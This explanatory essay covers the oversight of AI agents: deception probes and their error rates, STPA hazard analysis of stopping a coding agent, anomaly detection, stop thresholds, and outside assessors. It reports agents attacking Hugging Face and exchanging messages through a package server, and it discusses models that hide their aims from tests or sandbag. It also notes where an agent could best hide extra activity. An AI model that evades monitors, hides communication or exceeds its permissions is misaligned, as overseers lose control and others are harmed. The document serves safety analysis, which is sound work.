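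Still, Gurnee and colleagues say monitoring with the lens isn't sufficient. The lens reads single tokens, so a plan that has no one-word name may not show up clearly. It lists concepts without showing how they are connected, and some lists make no sense to the researchers. They also found that the model can do automatic tasks without using the representations the lens reads, so the lens might miss a bad habit that training had thoroughly ingrained.

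Training can change the readings as well. When Gurnee and colleagues trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to write ethical reflections if interrupted, words such as "honestly" appeared more often in its readings even when nobody interrupted it. Its honesty on two tests also improved, so in this case the words matched a change in behaviour. If a model were trained directly to produce reassuring readings, they might no longer match its behaviour.

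### What an alarm or a silence is worth

To decide what to do about an alarm, an overseer needs to know how common the problem is as well as how good the instrument is. Suppose that 1 session in 1,000 is deceptive, and that a probe catches 90 percent of deceptive sessions and raises a false alarm on 1 percent of honest ones. In 100,000 sessions, the results would be:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
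|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Honest | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,089 | 98,911 | 100,000 |

Only 90 of the 1,089 alarms (about 8 percent) are right, because there are so many honest sessions that 1 percent of them outnumber all the deceptive ones. When there is no alarm, the chance of deception is 10 in 98,911, or about 1 in 10,000.

An alarm still makes deception about 80 times as likely as before, so it's a good reason to look more closely. If a second check had the same error rates and its errors were independent of the first check's, it would also flag 81 of the 90 true alarms and about 10 of the 999 false ones. An alarm from both would be correct about 89 percent of the time. Even a weak alarm can be enough to justify a response that takes little effort, and Korbak and colleagues mention having the model try the step again.

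The next table applies the same calculation to published error rates, still assuming that 1 session in 1,000 is bad.

| Instrument | Catches | False alarms | Chance that an alarm is right | Chance of a problem after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on Llama 3.3 70B | 86.7% | 1% | 8.0% | 1 in 7,400 |
| *AgentDecept* probe, strict threshold | 18.9% | 1% | 1.9% | 1 in 1,200 |
| *AgentDecept* probe, looser threshold | 56.8% | 2% | 2.8% | 1 in 2,300 |
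| METR's trace detector | 99.3% | 3.8% | 2.5% | 1 in 137,000 |

When the *AgentDecept* probe raises no alarm at the strict threshold, the overseer's estimate hardly changes. Even these figures overstate the probe's performance, because they treat its false alarm rate per turn as a rate per session. The absence of an alarm from METR's detector is far more informative, but METR measured the detector's error rates on models using clues to mathematics problems, and those rates could be much higher for an agent planning sabotage.

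The base rate is the least certain number in the calculation. If 1 session in 10 were deceptive, the first probe's alarms would be right 91 percent of the time instead of 8 percent. Nobody knows this rate for a new model, and overseers often have to estimate it using the same monitors whose alarms they are trying to interpret.

If the overseer runs the same probe on the same activations twice, it will get the same score, so a second reading that doesn't flag deception adds no evidence of safety. If each reading of a session were independent, a second such reading would lower the chance of deception from about 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 98,000, and a third would lower it almost tenfold again.

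Readings from different parts of a session provide more evidence, but only about deception the probe can detect. Suppose five of the ten missed sessions contain a kind of deception that was absent from the probe's training data. The probe will not flag those five however often the overseer uses it, though more readings may expose the other five. The chance of deception when the probe flags nothing then can't fall below about 1 in 20,000. A thousand clean traces are limited in the same way if the model can do the harmful task without writing anything down.

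A different instrument helps more, provided that it misses different problems. A probe on the agent's own activations may catch what its trace leaves out. But a trace monitor and a probe that replays the transcript through another model both depend on the text the agent produced, so both will miss a problem that the text shows no sign of.

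## Hazard analysis: looking for wrong models in advance

Investigators usually discover a controller's wrong process model after an accident. Engineers can use hazard analysis to look for wrong models earlier, while they can still change the design. In STPA, the analyst decides which losses to prevent, draws the control loops, looks for unsafe control actions, and then works out why a controller might take each one. Analysts find most wrong models in the last step, but the earlier steps narrow the search.

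### An engineer who can stop an agent

Suppose a company's AI coding agent works on its software overnight, and an on-call engineer can stop it at any time. The company is invented, but several details come from *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026), which carries out all four steps for a typical AI company with such an agent.

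The first step is to define the losses and hazards. The loss is that the company no longer controls its code and servers. The hazard is that the agent acts on systems it has no permission to use. Leveson and Thomas separate the two because a loss can depend on things outside the designers' control, such as the wind direction after a radioactive leak, while a hazard is a state the designers can prevent. They also advise against using the word "unsafe" when describing a hazard. "The agent behaves unsafely" would give the analyst nothing definite to look for.

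Reversing the hazard gives the safety constraint that the agent must act only on systems it has permission to use. If the agent violates this constraint, a second one requires that someone or something detect the violation and stop the agent before it does lasting damage.

**Step 2: the control loop.** The engineer controls the agent, and the agent controls the code and servers. The engineer can instruct the agent, change its permissions or stop it. The servers send information back to the agent, and both send information back to the engineer. A stop command in the diagram means only that the company has provided a way to send one. Leveson and Thomas warn against assuming that the receiver will obey.

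To find out what feedback the engineer needs, the analyst works backwards from the engineer's responsibilities.

| What the engineer has to do | What the engineer must know | Feedback that would provide it |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the agent if it exceeds its permissions | What the agent may use and what it is using | Its current permissions, next to a live record of the systems it contacts |
| Avoid stopping it at a bad moment | Whether it is halfway through a change | The progress of each change that takes several steps |
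| Make sure that it has stopped | Whether any program it started is still running | A list of running programs that comes from the servers, not the agent |

If the engineer's screen shows only alerts and the agent's own progress messages, the analyst has found three gaps without having to imagine an accident.

**Step 3: unsafe control actions.** The analyst checks the stop command against the four kinds of unsafe control action. The engineer might fail to stop the agent when it exceeds its permissions, stop it while it is working normally, or stop it too late. The fourth kind, wrong duration, doesn't apply because a stop command is a single event.

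The first of these is that the engineer does not stop the agent when it exceeds its permissions. Leveson and Thomas insist that the "when" part describe the actual situation, not what the controller believes. If the analyst wrote "when the engineer wrongly thinks the agent is within its permissions", the analysis would leave out an engineer who knows the agent has exceeded them but has to wait for a manager's approval to stop it.

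**Step 4: loss scenarios.** Carlucci and colleagues use four questions that John Thomas developed for this step. Applied to the engineer, they are:

1. Could the engineer leave the agent running despite correct feedback?
2. Could wrong, late or missing feedback lead the engineer to leave it running?
3. Could the engineer send the stop command without it reaching the agent?
4. Could the command arrive without having the expected effect?

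The last two cover cases where the engineer acts correctly but the hazard continues. The table lists five false beliefs with their sources and a design requirement for each.

| What the engineer wrongly believes | Where the belief comes from | What the design must do |
|---|---|---|
| The agent is within its permissions because there are no alerts | The monitor doesn't cover agents on employees' own machines, and the screen looks the same either way | Show "not monitored" differently from "no alerts" |
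| The agent lost access to the live database yesterday | Somebody changed the permission list, but an old credential still works | Cancel old credentials when permissions change, and record which ones the agent uses |
| This is another false alarm | The last 20 alerts of this type were harmless | Show the action that set off the alert as well as its type |
| The security team is dealing with it | Both received the alert, and neither can see what the other has done | Make one person responsible for each alert, and show whether they have acted |
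| The agent has stopped | The screen confirms that the command was sent, but a program the agent started is still running | Confirm from the servers that all its programs have ended |

The last belief repeats the problem with the valve light at Three Mile Island. More alerts would not correct any of the five beliefs, and would probably make the engineer quicker to dismiss the next alert as a false alarm.

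The analysis may also show that the engineer is the wrong controller for the job. Suppose an alert takes 1 minute to arrive, the engineer needs 4 minutes to wake up, read it and respond, and the agent can order a database deletion 2 minutes after exceeding its permissions. The engineer will be 3 minutes too late, however good the screen is. The company could hold every deletion for more than 3 minutes, or have a program block such deletions automatically. Carlucci and colleagues derive a similar constraint: if oversight is slower than the agent, the company must slow the agent down or hold back its output. A blocking program would have its own process model, which could also be wrong, so the analyst would have to repeat the steps for that program.

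### Six ways to be wrong about an AI system

The quality of step 4 depends on which false beliefs the analyst thinks of. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) offers prompts for analysts whose systems include AI. It describes six ways an overseer's process model can be wrong.

| What the overseer believes | What is the case |
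|---|---|
| Training rewarded the aim the developers intended | It rewarded something slightly different, and the tests didn't reveal the difference |
| The system pursues the aim it was trained for | It acquired another aim during training, and behaved as intended in the tests |
| Testing has confirmed the system's aims | The system recognised the tests and hid its aims until it was unlikely to be caught |
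| The system can't do certain things | It can, because new abilities emerged or because it deliberately did badly in tests |
| The system is capable enough for its task | It isn't, and people rely on it anyway |
| The system is working in conditions like those of its training | Conditions have changed, its behaviour has changed with them, and the monitoring has missed this |

An overseer who misjudged the system's aims in any of the first three ways would have the same good test results as evidence. The analyst can't tell these errors apart by looking at the results again, and has to ask what the tests would have shown if the overseer's belief were false. Underestimating the system's ability and overestimating it need opposite corrections, so telling staff always to assume the system is more capable than it looks would reduce the first error but make the second more likely.

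These prompts would add a possible mistake to the example of the on-call engineer. After seeing that the company's safeguards had blocked a forbidden command, the engineer might consider the matter closed, wrongly believing that the agent couldn't find another route. But none of the six prompts covers what the agent is doing now or which systems it can reach, which were the main gaps in the example. Barrett and colleagues deal with faulty feedback separately, so an analyst who used only these prompts would miss problems that drawing the control loop reveals.

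Barrett and colleagues cover only human oversight of a single system that contains AI, while that system is in use. They leave out collusion between agents in different systems, interactions among agents within one system, automated controllers, and the managers and regulators above the overseer. They tried their framework on a hypothetical intelligence agency that uses an AI agent to monitor chats and flag possible bomb threats. They found the framework straightforward to apply, and many of their general causes fitted the case. This shows that they can use their own prompts, but not that the prompts would help other analysts find more hazards.

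### What company documents suggest about coding agents

Carlucci and colleagues built their typical company from safety frameworks, risk reports, other company publications and laws. They assumed the company already had substantial safeguards, including monitoring, code review and restrictions on what agents can run. They then used STPA and two related methods to look for ways people could still lose control.

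Their main STPA example is a safety team that stops an agent only after it has produced something harmful. The team might recognise the danger in time but be delayed by internal procedures, or the warning might wait in a queue. The documents make such delays plausible. OpenAI reported a delay of about 30 minutes before review, and Anthropic wrote that its staff often use Claude Mythos Preview for tasks lasting hours or a day. Both companies describe monitoring that happens after a session ends, so a reviewer may approve the agent's code before the monitor's risk score arrives.

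Two other findings come from the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), in which the analyst looks for ordinary variations in people's work that could combine to cause harm without any single failure. The first is that when a company installs a new model, its monitors may still be tuned to the old one, so a belief that the monitors cover the agent can suddenly become false. The second is that when an agent submits code with an explanation, the reviewer tends to check whether the code does what the explanation describes instead of judging it independently. Carlucci and colleagues argue that this would affect even a careful reviewer with plenty of time, but they didn't measure it. If they are right, a company could adapt a design that Buçinca and colleagues tested by hiding the agent's explanation until the reviewer has judged the code.

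FRAM also drew attention to the policies that govern several safeguards at once. Under pressure to work faster, a company might grant more exceptions to its permission rules, remove monitoring rules that seldom catch anything, and leave its review rules unchanged while the amount of code grows. Each decision could be reasonable on its own, but the safeguards would weaken at the same time, so a manager who relied on one to catch what another missed would be increasingly wrong.

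The third method, Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA), is a way to check an organisation's plans for missing controllers, responsibilities and feedback. Carlucci and colleagues found four tasks for which the public documents name nobody:

- keeping the rules on the model's access up to date
- assessing catastrophic risks from internal use and summarising them every quarter
- pausing or restricting a model when confidence in it falls
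- reporting safety incidents to the regulator.

They also found a named officer who can allow a model into internal use before its audit is complete, but no named officer who can cut back its use. Companies may have assigned these tasks without saying so publicly. If they haven't, several teams could each assume that another is responsible, as the groups that checked the Titan IV software did.

Neither paper uses operational data. Barrett and colleagues draw on existing literature and their hypothetical case, while Carlucci and colleagues draw on documents about how companies intend to work. Carlucci and colleagues say they have not confirmed that the hazards they identify occur in practice. In July 2026, OpenAI failed to stop its agents before they attacked Hugging Face. This is a real example of late intervention, but one case can't show how common the problem is.

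To find out, a company would need figures such as the time from an alert to an intervention, the amount of agent-written code per reviewer, and the number and age of exceptions to its permission rules. Carlucci and colleagues suggest publishing summaries of such figures and giving the full data only to an auditor, because the details could help an attacker.

### A comparison with an older method

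Leveson and Thomas wrote in 2018 that, in all the comparisons made so far, STPA had found every cause identified by older methods, as well as many others. That claim calls for some caution, because Leveson wrote in 2026 that there had been very few scientific comparisons with HAZOP (hazard and operability study), a method common in the chemical industry. She also found weaknesses in the published ones, such as very simple test cases. Some of these weaknesses put STPA at a disadvantage, since the teams using it often had little experience.

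In HAZOP, a team of experts examines a process for deviations from its intended operation, such as a pipe with no flow. Leveson considers the best comparison to be a 2022 study by Jamal and colleagues of a carbon dioxide removal system at a fertiliser plant. Before the system went into use, a qualified team carried out a HAZOP and recommended 436 actions. The plant later had a hydrogen fire. The team had not identified one of the contributing causes, which was that a seal gas supply valve needed to shut off when a reactor called a methanator shut down.

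A separate team then applied STPA to the same system, using only information from before the plant started operating and knowing nothing about the fire. According to Leveson, this team identified the causes of the fire and the corrections that would have prevented it, with less than half the people and less than half the time. Both teams found ordinary physical faults such as a blocked valve, but the HAZOP team did not adequately consider the main sources of wrong process models: missing feedback, operators' false assumptions about the automation, and conflicting commands from different controllers.

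The choice of plant favoured STPA, however, because HAZOP had already missed something important there. A fairer test would include a range of plants, some with accidents that the HAZOP team had foreseen, to see whether STPA also misses things that HAZOP catches. Leveson's account doesn't give the total number of recommendations the STPA team made, so readers can't tell how many were unnecessary. She also has an interest in the result because she created STAMP. The study is good evidence that STPA can find causes that a competent HAZOP team overlooks, but it can't show how often this happens, and it didn't involve an AI agent.

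### Objections to STPA

Carlucci and colleagues accept the objection that other analysts could draw a different control structure from the same documents and find different hazards. They argue that this is true of qualitative safety methods in general, and that STPA at least lets others inspect the analysts' judgements. Each scenario is linked to an unsafe action, a hazard and a loss, so a second team can find where it disagrees.

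The differences between teams can even help estimate how many false beliefs neither team found. Suppose one team finds 20 false beliefs and another finds 15, with 12 in common. Together they have found 23. The second team found 12 of the first team's 20, or 60 percent. If it found the same share of all the false beliefs, the total is 15 / 0.6 = 25, so about two remain that neither team found.

This estimate assumes that the teams work independently and that all the beliefs are equally easy to find. Two teams that rely on the same experts will tend to miss the same things, which makes the estimate too low. At Moerdijk, any number of teams could have asked Shell whether ethylbenzene reacted with the catalyst and received the same wrong answer.

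STPA also gives no probabilities, which makes it hard to decide what to fix first. Leveson and Thomas suggest ranking results by the losses they lead to. But seven of the eight hazards that Carlucci and colleagues identify can lead to a loss of control over the company's code or infrastructure, so this ranking would barely separate them. Carlucci and colleagues decline to rank their findings because they lack the data, and they argue that invented figures would give a false impression of precision.

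That is a good reason not to publish made-up probabilities, but a company with 30 scenarios and money to fix five still has to choose. It can start with changes that are cheap or that address several scenarios at once. For example, getting confirmation of a stop from the servers would help both when the command never arrived and when a program kept running despite it. For the rest, the company would have to collect its own incident data or rely on judgement.

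Another difficulty is the number of possible situations. If the engineer's process model contains 10 yes-or-no facts about the agent, there are 2^10 = 1,024 combinations to consider for each command. With 20 facts, there are more than a million. Even in a simple structure with three controllers and seven control actions, Carlucci and colleagues identified 22 unsafe control actions and about 250 loss scenarios.

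The usual reply is to start with a coarse model and add detail only where it affects a hazard. Leveson and Thomas recommend starting with no more than about seven to ten hazards. Carlucci and colleagues instead generated the scenarios first, using a language model, and checked them. They then had a second instance of the model group the scenarios into about 30 types. This made the results manageable, but a type such as "feedback missing or delayed" doesn't identify the false belief or the missing signal, which a designer needs to know. Carlucci and colleagues also warn that the language model may have influenced which scenarios they considered.

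No one has tested whether STPA would work for AI far more capable than its overseers, and Barrett and colleagues call it an open question. They note that analysts have applied STPA to organisations in which a chief executive controls thousands of people who are together far more capable than the executive. But they accept that AI may differ from people in its speed and in the scale on which it can deceive. Many copies of one model might also work in secret towards a single aim, which a large staff seldom does.

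Barrett and colleagues argue that even if nobody could control such a system, the analysis could still be valuable by showing designers that they should not build it. It can do so only if it reveals the problem. An agent that works against its controls can use a route that the analysts left out of their diagram. OpenAI's agents found such a route when they used a package server to exchange messages. An analysis that showed no connection between those agents could have looked complete.

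## Noticing a wrong model in operation and acting safely in doubt

Even a good hazard analysis misses some false beliefs, and controllers acquire others once a system is in use. A controller can often detect them by comparing its model's predictions with what happens. The system usually keeps running in the meantime, so the controller also needs a way to act safely before it knows which belief is false.

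### Testing the residual

Readings vary at random, so a small residual means little by itself. Suppose an overseer's model predicts that an AI agent will contact 10 outside servers an hour, with a standard deviation (the typical size of the random variation) of 2. The log shows 17. The usual test divides the residual by the standard deviation and squares the result:

((17 − 10) / 2)² = 12.25

If the model is right and the variation follows a bell curve, this number stays below 3.84 for 95 percent of readings. A value of 12.25 or more would occur about once in 2,150 readings, so the overseer has good reason to suspect the model. *Tuning Windowed Chi-Squared Detectors for Sensor Attacks* (2017) describes the same test for several sensors at once.

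The threshold determines how many false alarms the overseer gets. *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks* (2017) measures this by the average number of readings between false alarms, which is 1 divided by the false-alarm rate. At a rate of 5 percent, an hourly log produces a false alarm every 20 readings on average, or slightly more than one a day.

A large residual shows that something is wrong, but not what it is. The agent may have a new task, the log may count some servers twice, or the agent may be looking for a way into another company's systems.

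The standard deviation is also part of the model. If the true standard deviation were 4, the reading of 17 would score only 3.06 and be unremarkable. An overseer who still assumed 2 would get a false alarm about one hour in three. *Model-Based Detection of Anomalous Events in Submarine Cables Using Distributed Deformation Sensing* (2026) recommends setting the threshold from real data when the variation doesn't follow a bell curve or when successive readings are related. An agent's activity probably meets both conditions, since busy hours tend to follow one another.

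### Small residuals on one side

Suppose now that the agent contacts 11 servers in some hours and 12 in others, but never 10 or fewer. These readings score 0.25 and 1, nowhere near 3.84. But random errors tend to cancel out in an average, and a constant error doesn't, so the overseer can test the average of n residuals. After eight hours with an average residual of 1.5, the result is

n × (average residual / standard deviation)² = 8 × (1.5 / 2)² = 4.5

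This is above the threshold, although no single hour came close to it. The submarine cable study applies such a test to a moving window of recent readings. A longer window can reveal a smaller error but takes longer to do so.

Another method, CUSUM (cumulative sum), keeps a running total. A simple version adds each residual, subtracts an allowance, and resets the total to zero whenever it would go negative. With an allowance of 0.5, hourly residuals averaging 1.5 raise the total by 1 an hour, so it passes an alarm level of 8 after about nine hours. Residuals averaging 0.75 would take about 33 hours. When the model is right, the total keeps returning to zero, as *Wavelet-Packet-based Noise Signatures With Higher-Order Statistics for Anomaly Prediction* (2025) explains for a version that uses squared residuals.

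The more weight a controller gives each new reading, the harder its errors are to notice. The leaking tank produced a lasting residual of 10 cm at a weight of 0.1, but at 0.5 the residual would be only 2 cm.

Errors are also harder to detect in quantities that naturally vary a lot. If an agent reads 50 more files a day than predicted, the score is 25 when the standard deviation is 10, but 0.25 when it is 100. An agent that wanted to hide extra activity would do best to put it where its ordinary work varies most.

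Some false beliefs never produce a residual. For example, a controller that is wrong about the acidity of the water in a tank can still predict the water level correctly. *Grounds for Suspicion* (2021) uses residuals to detect attacks on industrial plants, and its predictions rely on the plant being observable. Months of small residuals would support an overseer's beliefs about an agent's logged activity, but not beliefs about aims that have not yet affected the logs.

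### Better feedback and its costs

The remedy depends on why the existing feedback failed to correct the model.

| Remedy | Failure it addresses | Cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Measure the state instead of the command | A command that had no effect | Another sensor to maintain, which can also be wrong |
| Add a channel that fails for different reasons | An instrument that is faulty or can't detect the problem | More complexity, and a need to decide which channel to trust |
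| Send a deliberate test input | Two explanations that fit the same readings | Disturbs the process, and an AI system may recognise the test |
| Monitor the assumptions behind the design | A change that nobody reported | Regular work that usually finds nothing |

A light connected to the relief valve itself would have shown the operators at Three Mile Island that the valve was open. But designers can also choose the wrong state to measure. The sensors on the airliner that slid along a wet runway measured wheel speed correctly, but the software needed data on whether the aircraft was on the ground.

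A second channel helps most when it doesn't share the first one's weaknesses. Suppose each of two monitors misses 10 of every 100 dangerous actions. If their misses are independent, both will miss only 1 in 100. But if both miss 3 of the 100 for the same reason, and their other misses are independent, the pair will miss about 3.5. Adding a third monitor with the same weakness lowers that only to about 3.

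*A Systems Approach to Risk Management Through Leading Safety Indicators* (Leveson, 2015) gives two examples of backups that failed together. The blowout preventer on the Deepwater Horizon oil rig had redundant units that shared a cause of failure. On the space shuttle Challenger, engineers had assumed that the O-rings sealing the booster rockets' joints would fail independently. Tests had disproved this assumption many years before the fatal launch, but nobody had corrected the database at the NASA centre where managers made the launch decision.

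Extra channels can also cause problems. When NASA flight-tested an experimental aircraft with two versions of its control software, every software fault came from the code that managed the redundancy.

The servers' network records are a good second channel for an AI agent because the agent doesn't write them. Checking an agent's reports against earlier records can catch most false claims, as Yang and colleagues showed with their detector.

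A deliberate test input can distinguish between explanations when more readings would not. An operator who can't tell whether a tank is filling or its gauge is drifting could shut the supply valve for a minute. If the reading keeps rising, the gauge is probably drifting. Control theorists call this dual control, because the same action affects the process and provides information about it. The Soviet engineer Alexander Feldbaum introduced the idea in 1960.

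Successful control can make such tests more necessary. A controller that holds a process steady learns little about how the process would respond to a large change, and a company that never stops its agent doesn't know whether the stop command works. The company can find out by running a drill, though this will interrupt some work.

### Monitoring the assumptions behind a design

Companies often track general warning signs, such as leaks or overdue maintenance. Leveson argues that leaks would not have revealed the rising risk in the major process accidents of recent decades. She proposes assumption-based leading indicators, which warn when an assumption behind a system's safety has become false or weak.

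Leveson wants each indicator to specify the assumption, how and when somebody will check it, and what they will do if it is false. Applied to an invented company with a coding agent, some of the indicators might look like this:

| Assumption | How and when to check it | What to do if it is false |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers notice serious defects in the agent's code | Plant a known defect every week and record whether they find it | Give each reviewer less code |
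| The monitor covers every tool the agent can use | Compare its list with the servers' records whenever somebody adds a tool | Block the tool until the monitor covers it |
| The on-call engineer can stop the agent in time | Hold an unannounced drill every month | Delay actions that nobody can undo |

Besides indicators, the method uses shaping actions, which help keep an assumption true, and hedging actions, which prepare for it to fail. An interlock that forces two events to happen in the right order is a shaping action. The method also uses signposts, which are foreseeable changes that should trigger a new analysis. The change of catalyst at Shell Moerdijk was such a change.

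A company should decide in advance how to respond to warning signs, because people tend to dismiss evidence that conflicts with their goals. Two years before the 1984 gas leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, an audit found that many safety devices were inoperable or inadequate. The company did not make sure they were fixed.

Leveson reports an experiment that tried a related method, developed by Dokas and colleagues, at a drinking water plant. The method identified 43 warning signs, only 6 of which the plant already used. Managers and staff thought 14 were important enough to add to the plant's safety management system. So the method can find signs that experienced people have overlooked but consider useful once they see them. The experiment doesn't show that watching for these signs prevented any accidents.

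Leveson's most debatable proposal is to include any assumption that could plausibly fail during the system's lifetime, without estimating how likely that is. She defends this by citing bad estimates. She says Boeing assumed one battery incident per 10 million flight hours for its 787, but two occurred in the first 52,000 hours. If the assumed rate had been right, the chance of at least two incidents in that time would have been about 1 in 74,000.

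Leveson argues that the list of assumptions to check need not be endless, even though almost anything could fail, because most assumptions need good design and preparation rather than constant checking. An early version of her method found 250 potential risks in a NASA safety programme, most of which needed no continual assessment. Before it lost Columbia, NASA was collecting 600 measurements a month on the shuttle, and none of them helped to predict the loss. Leveson accepts that her experience with the method isn't scientific proof that it is feasible.

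### Too many alarms

A company that tests 200 measurements every minute at the 5 percent threshold will get 10 false alarms a minute, even if its model is perfect. Raising the threshold from 3.84 to 10.83 reduces this to 12 an hour but makes real faults harder to detect. A fault that shifts a reading by two standard deviations would set off an alarm about half the time at the lower threshold and 10 percent of the time at the higher one. The chance of at least one alarm in ten independent readings at the higher threshold is about 65 percent, so raising the threshold mainly delays the detection of a lasting fault.

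Whether that delay is acceptable depends on how fast harm can follow. People may also raise a threshold just to stop nuisance alarms. At Bhopal, managers turned off the refrigeration that kept the stored chemical cool, and the plant raised the high-temperature alarm threshold to match, which removed the chance of an early warning.

Matching the response to the strength of the evidence is better. After a weak alarm, a program could delay one of the agent's actions for a few minutes, and only a strong or repeated alarm would wake an engineer. The engineer would receive fewer alarms, and the company could keep the sensitive threshold.

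### When to stop

An overseer who receives an alarm rarely knows what is happening. Acting on the most likely explanation can be a serious mistake, because an agent that is probably harmless may still be too dangerous to leave running. The overseer should consider how likely each possibility is and how much harm it would do.

Suppose that stopping an agent costs 1 unit of lost work, even if the stop proves needless, and that failing to prevent the harm costs 50. If the chance of harm is p, carrying on has an average cost of 50p. If the stop always works, it costs less than carrying on when

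50p > 1, or p > 2%

If engineers stop operations when the risk is exactly 2 percent, 49 of every 50 stops will prove needless. A company that treats every needless stop as a mistake will teach its engineers to wait for too much evidence.

If the stop works only a fraction s of the time, the threshold becomes 2% / s. If it works half the time, the engineer should use it when the risk exceeds 4%. An unreliable stop prevents less harm, which raises the threshold without making the agent any safer, so the company needs another way to limit what the agent can do. Stopping can also cause harm, for example when the agent is halfway through moving data, and the overseer has to add that harm to the cost of stopping.

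The overseer may also misjudge the probability. The table shows the average cost of three such mistakes, with a stop that always works.

| Estimated chance of harm | True chance | Decision | Average cost | Cost of the best decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | Carry on | 2.5 | 1 |
| 5% | 1% | Stop | 1 | 0.5 |
| 10% | 40% | Stop | 1 | 1 |

The third estimate is 30 percentage points too low, but the error does no damage because both it and the correct figure are above the threshold. This partly answers Leveson's objection to probabilities, since the overseer only needs to know whether the risk is above or below 2 percent. The answer is weaker when an estimate is as inaccurate as Boeing's.

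If the overseer thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.1 percent or 10 percent, the overseer should use the average, 5.05 percent, and therefore stop. An overseer who used only the more comforting estimate of 0.1 percent would carry on.

Misjudging the cost of harm changes the stopping threshold itself. If the harm would really cost 500, the overseer should stop when the risk reaches 0.2 percent. A company may underestimate the cost because much of the harm would fall on others, as it did when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. If a company counts only a tenth of a harm that costs 50, it won't stop until the risk reaches 20 percent.

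Sometimes the overseer can check for danger before deciding. At a risk of 5 percent, stopping causes a loss of 1 and carrying on causes an average loss of 2.5. With a perfect check, the overseer would stop only when necessary, and the average loss would be 0.05 plus any loss from the check itself. The check is therefore worth making if it causes a loss of less than 0.95, assuming that no harm happens while it is made. A check that misses 10 percent of dangers would still be worthwhile at this risk if making it caused little loss. But at a risk of 50 percent, the missed dangers alone would cause an average loss of 2.5, so the overseer should stop at once.

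The overseer may also be able to restrict the agent instead of stopping it. Suppose removing its access to the live servers causes a loss of 0.1 and prevents 80 percent of the harm. Restricting the agent then has the lowest expected loss when the risk is between 0.25 and 9 percent, and above 9 percent a full stop is better.

OpenAI made a partial stop of this kind in August 2026. According to OpenAI's *pacing our model development*, the company kept on hold its largest planned run of one type of training while it continued smaller-scale training and testing. It started the large run on 28 August.

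### Legal duties and company promises

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's abilities and limits, notice anomalies, remain aware of automation bias, override the system's output, and stop it in a safe state. Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

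These duties don't apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amending law postponed the high-risk duties. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that count as high-risk because of their use, such as screening job applicants, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety laws. An AI company's internal coding agent would probably belong to neither group.

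Article 14 also sets no minimum for how many errors an overseer must catch. The trial with doctors in Pakistan suggests that being aware of automation bias may not be enough.

AI companies have made voluntary promises that would take effect sooner. In September 2026, Anthropic promised independent evaluators deep access to its work, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to match it. Both companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that includes outside assessment.

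Anthropic has begun to carry out its promise by giving a team from METR employee-like access, as *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October. The company wants evaluators to understand its systems as well as it does. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR staff have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture remain off limits. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about risks but can require narrow redactions, which METR may publicly question.

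The arrangement has already produced a public report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR therefore understands the company better than it can show the public, and readers have to take more of its reasoning on trust.

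On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four outside assessors. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* and the blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describe the scope of their work:

| Assessor | What it will examine | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would detect it | Six people for four months |
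| Goodfire | Models' internal activity during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some findings published |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than METR had proposed, with a second study of monitoring not yet fully agreed |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, and no public results about internal-only models |

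The assessors' access falls short of the employee-like access Altman promised. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, who says that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem free to talk to employees. Apollo Research must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who isn't on an approved list. OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

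The limits matter because outside assessors are a useful second channel only if they can learn what a company's leaders don't know or don't want to report. Assessors who couldn't read internal messages or talk freely to staff might easily have missed the agents' message board, as OpenAI's own incident leaders did. thezvi adds that none of the four projects will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices.

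Both companies also choose their own assessors, which concerns experts, according to Reuters. OpenAI has agreed to let Apollo Research publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, which is a partial safeguard (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). The assessors had not published their findings when OpenAI announced the four agreements.
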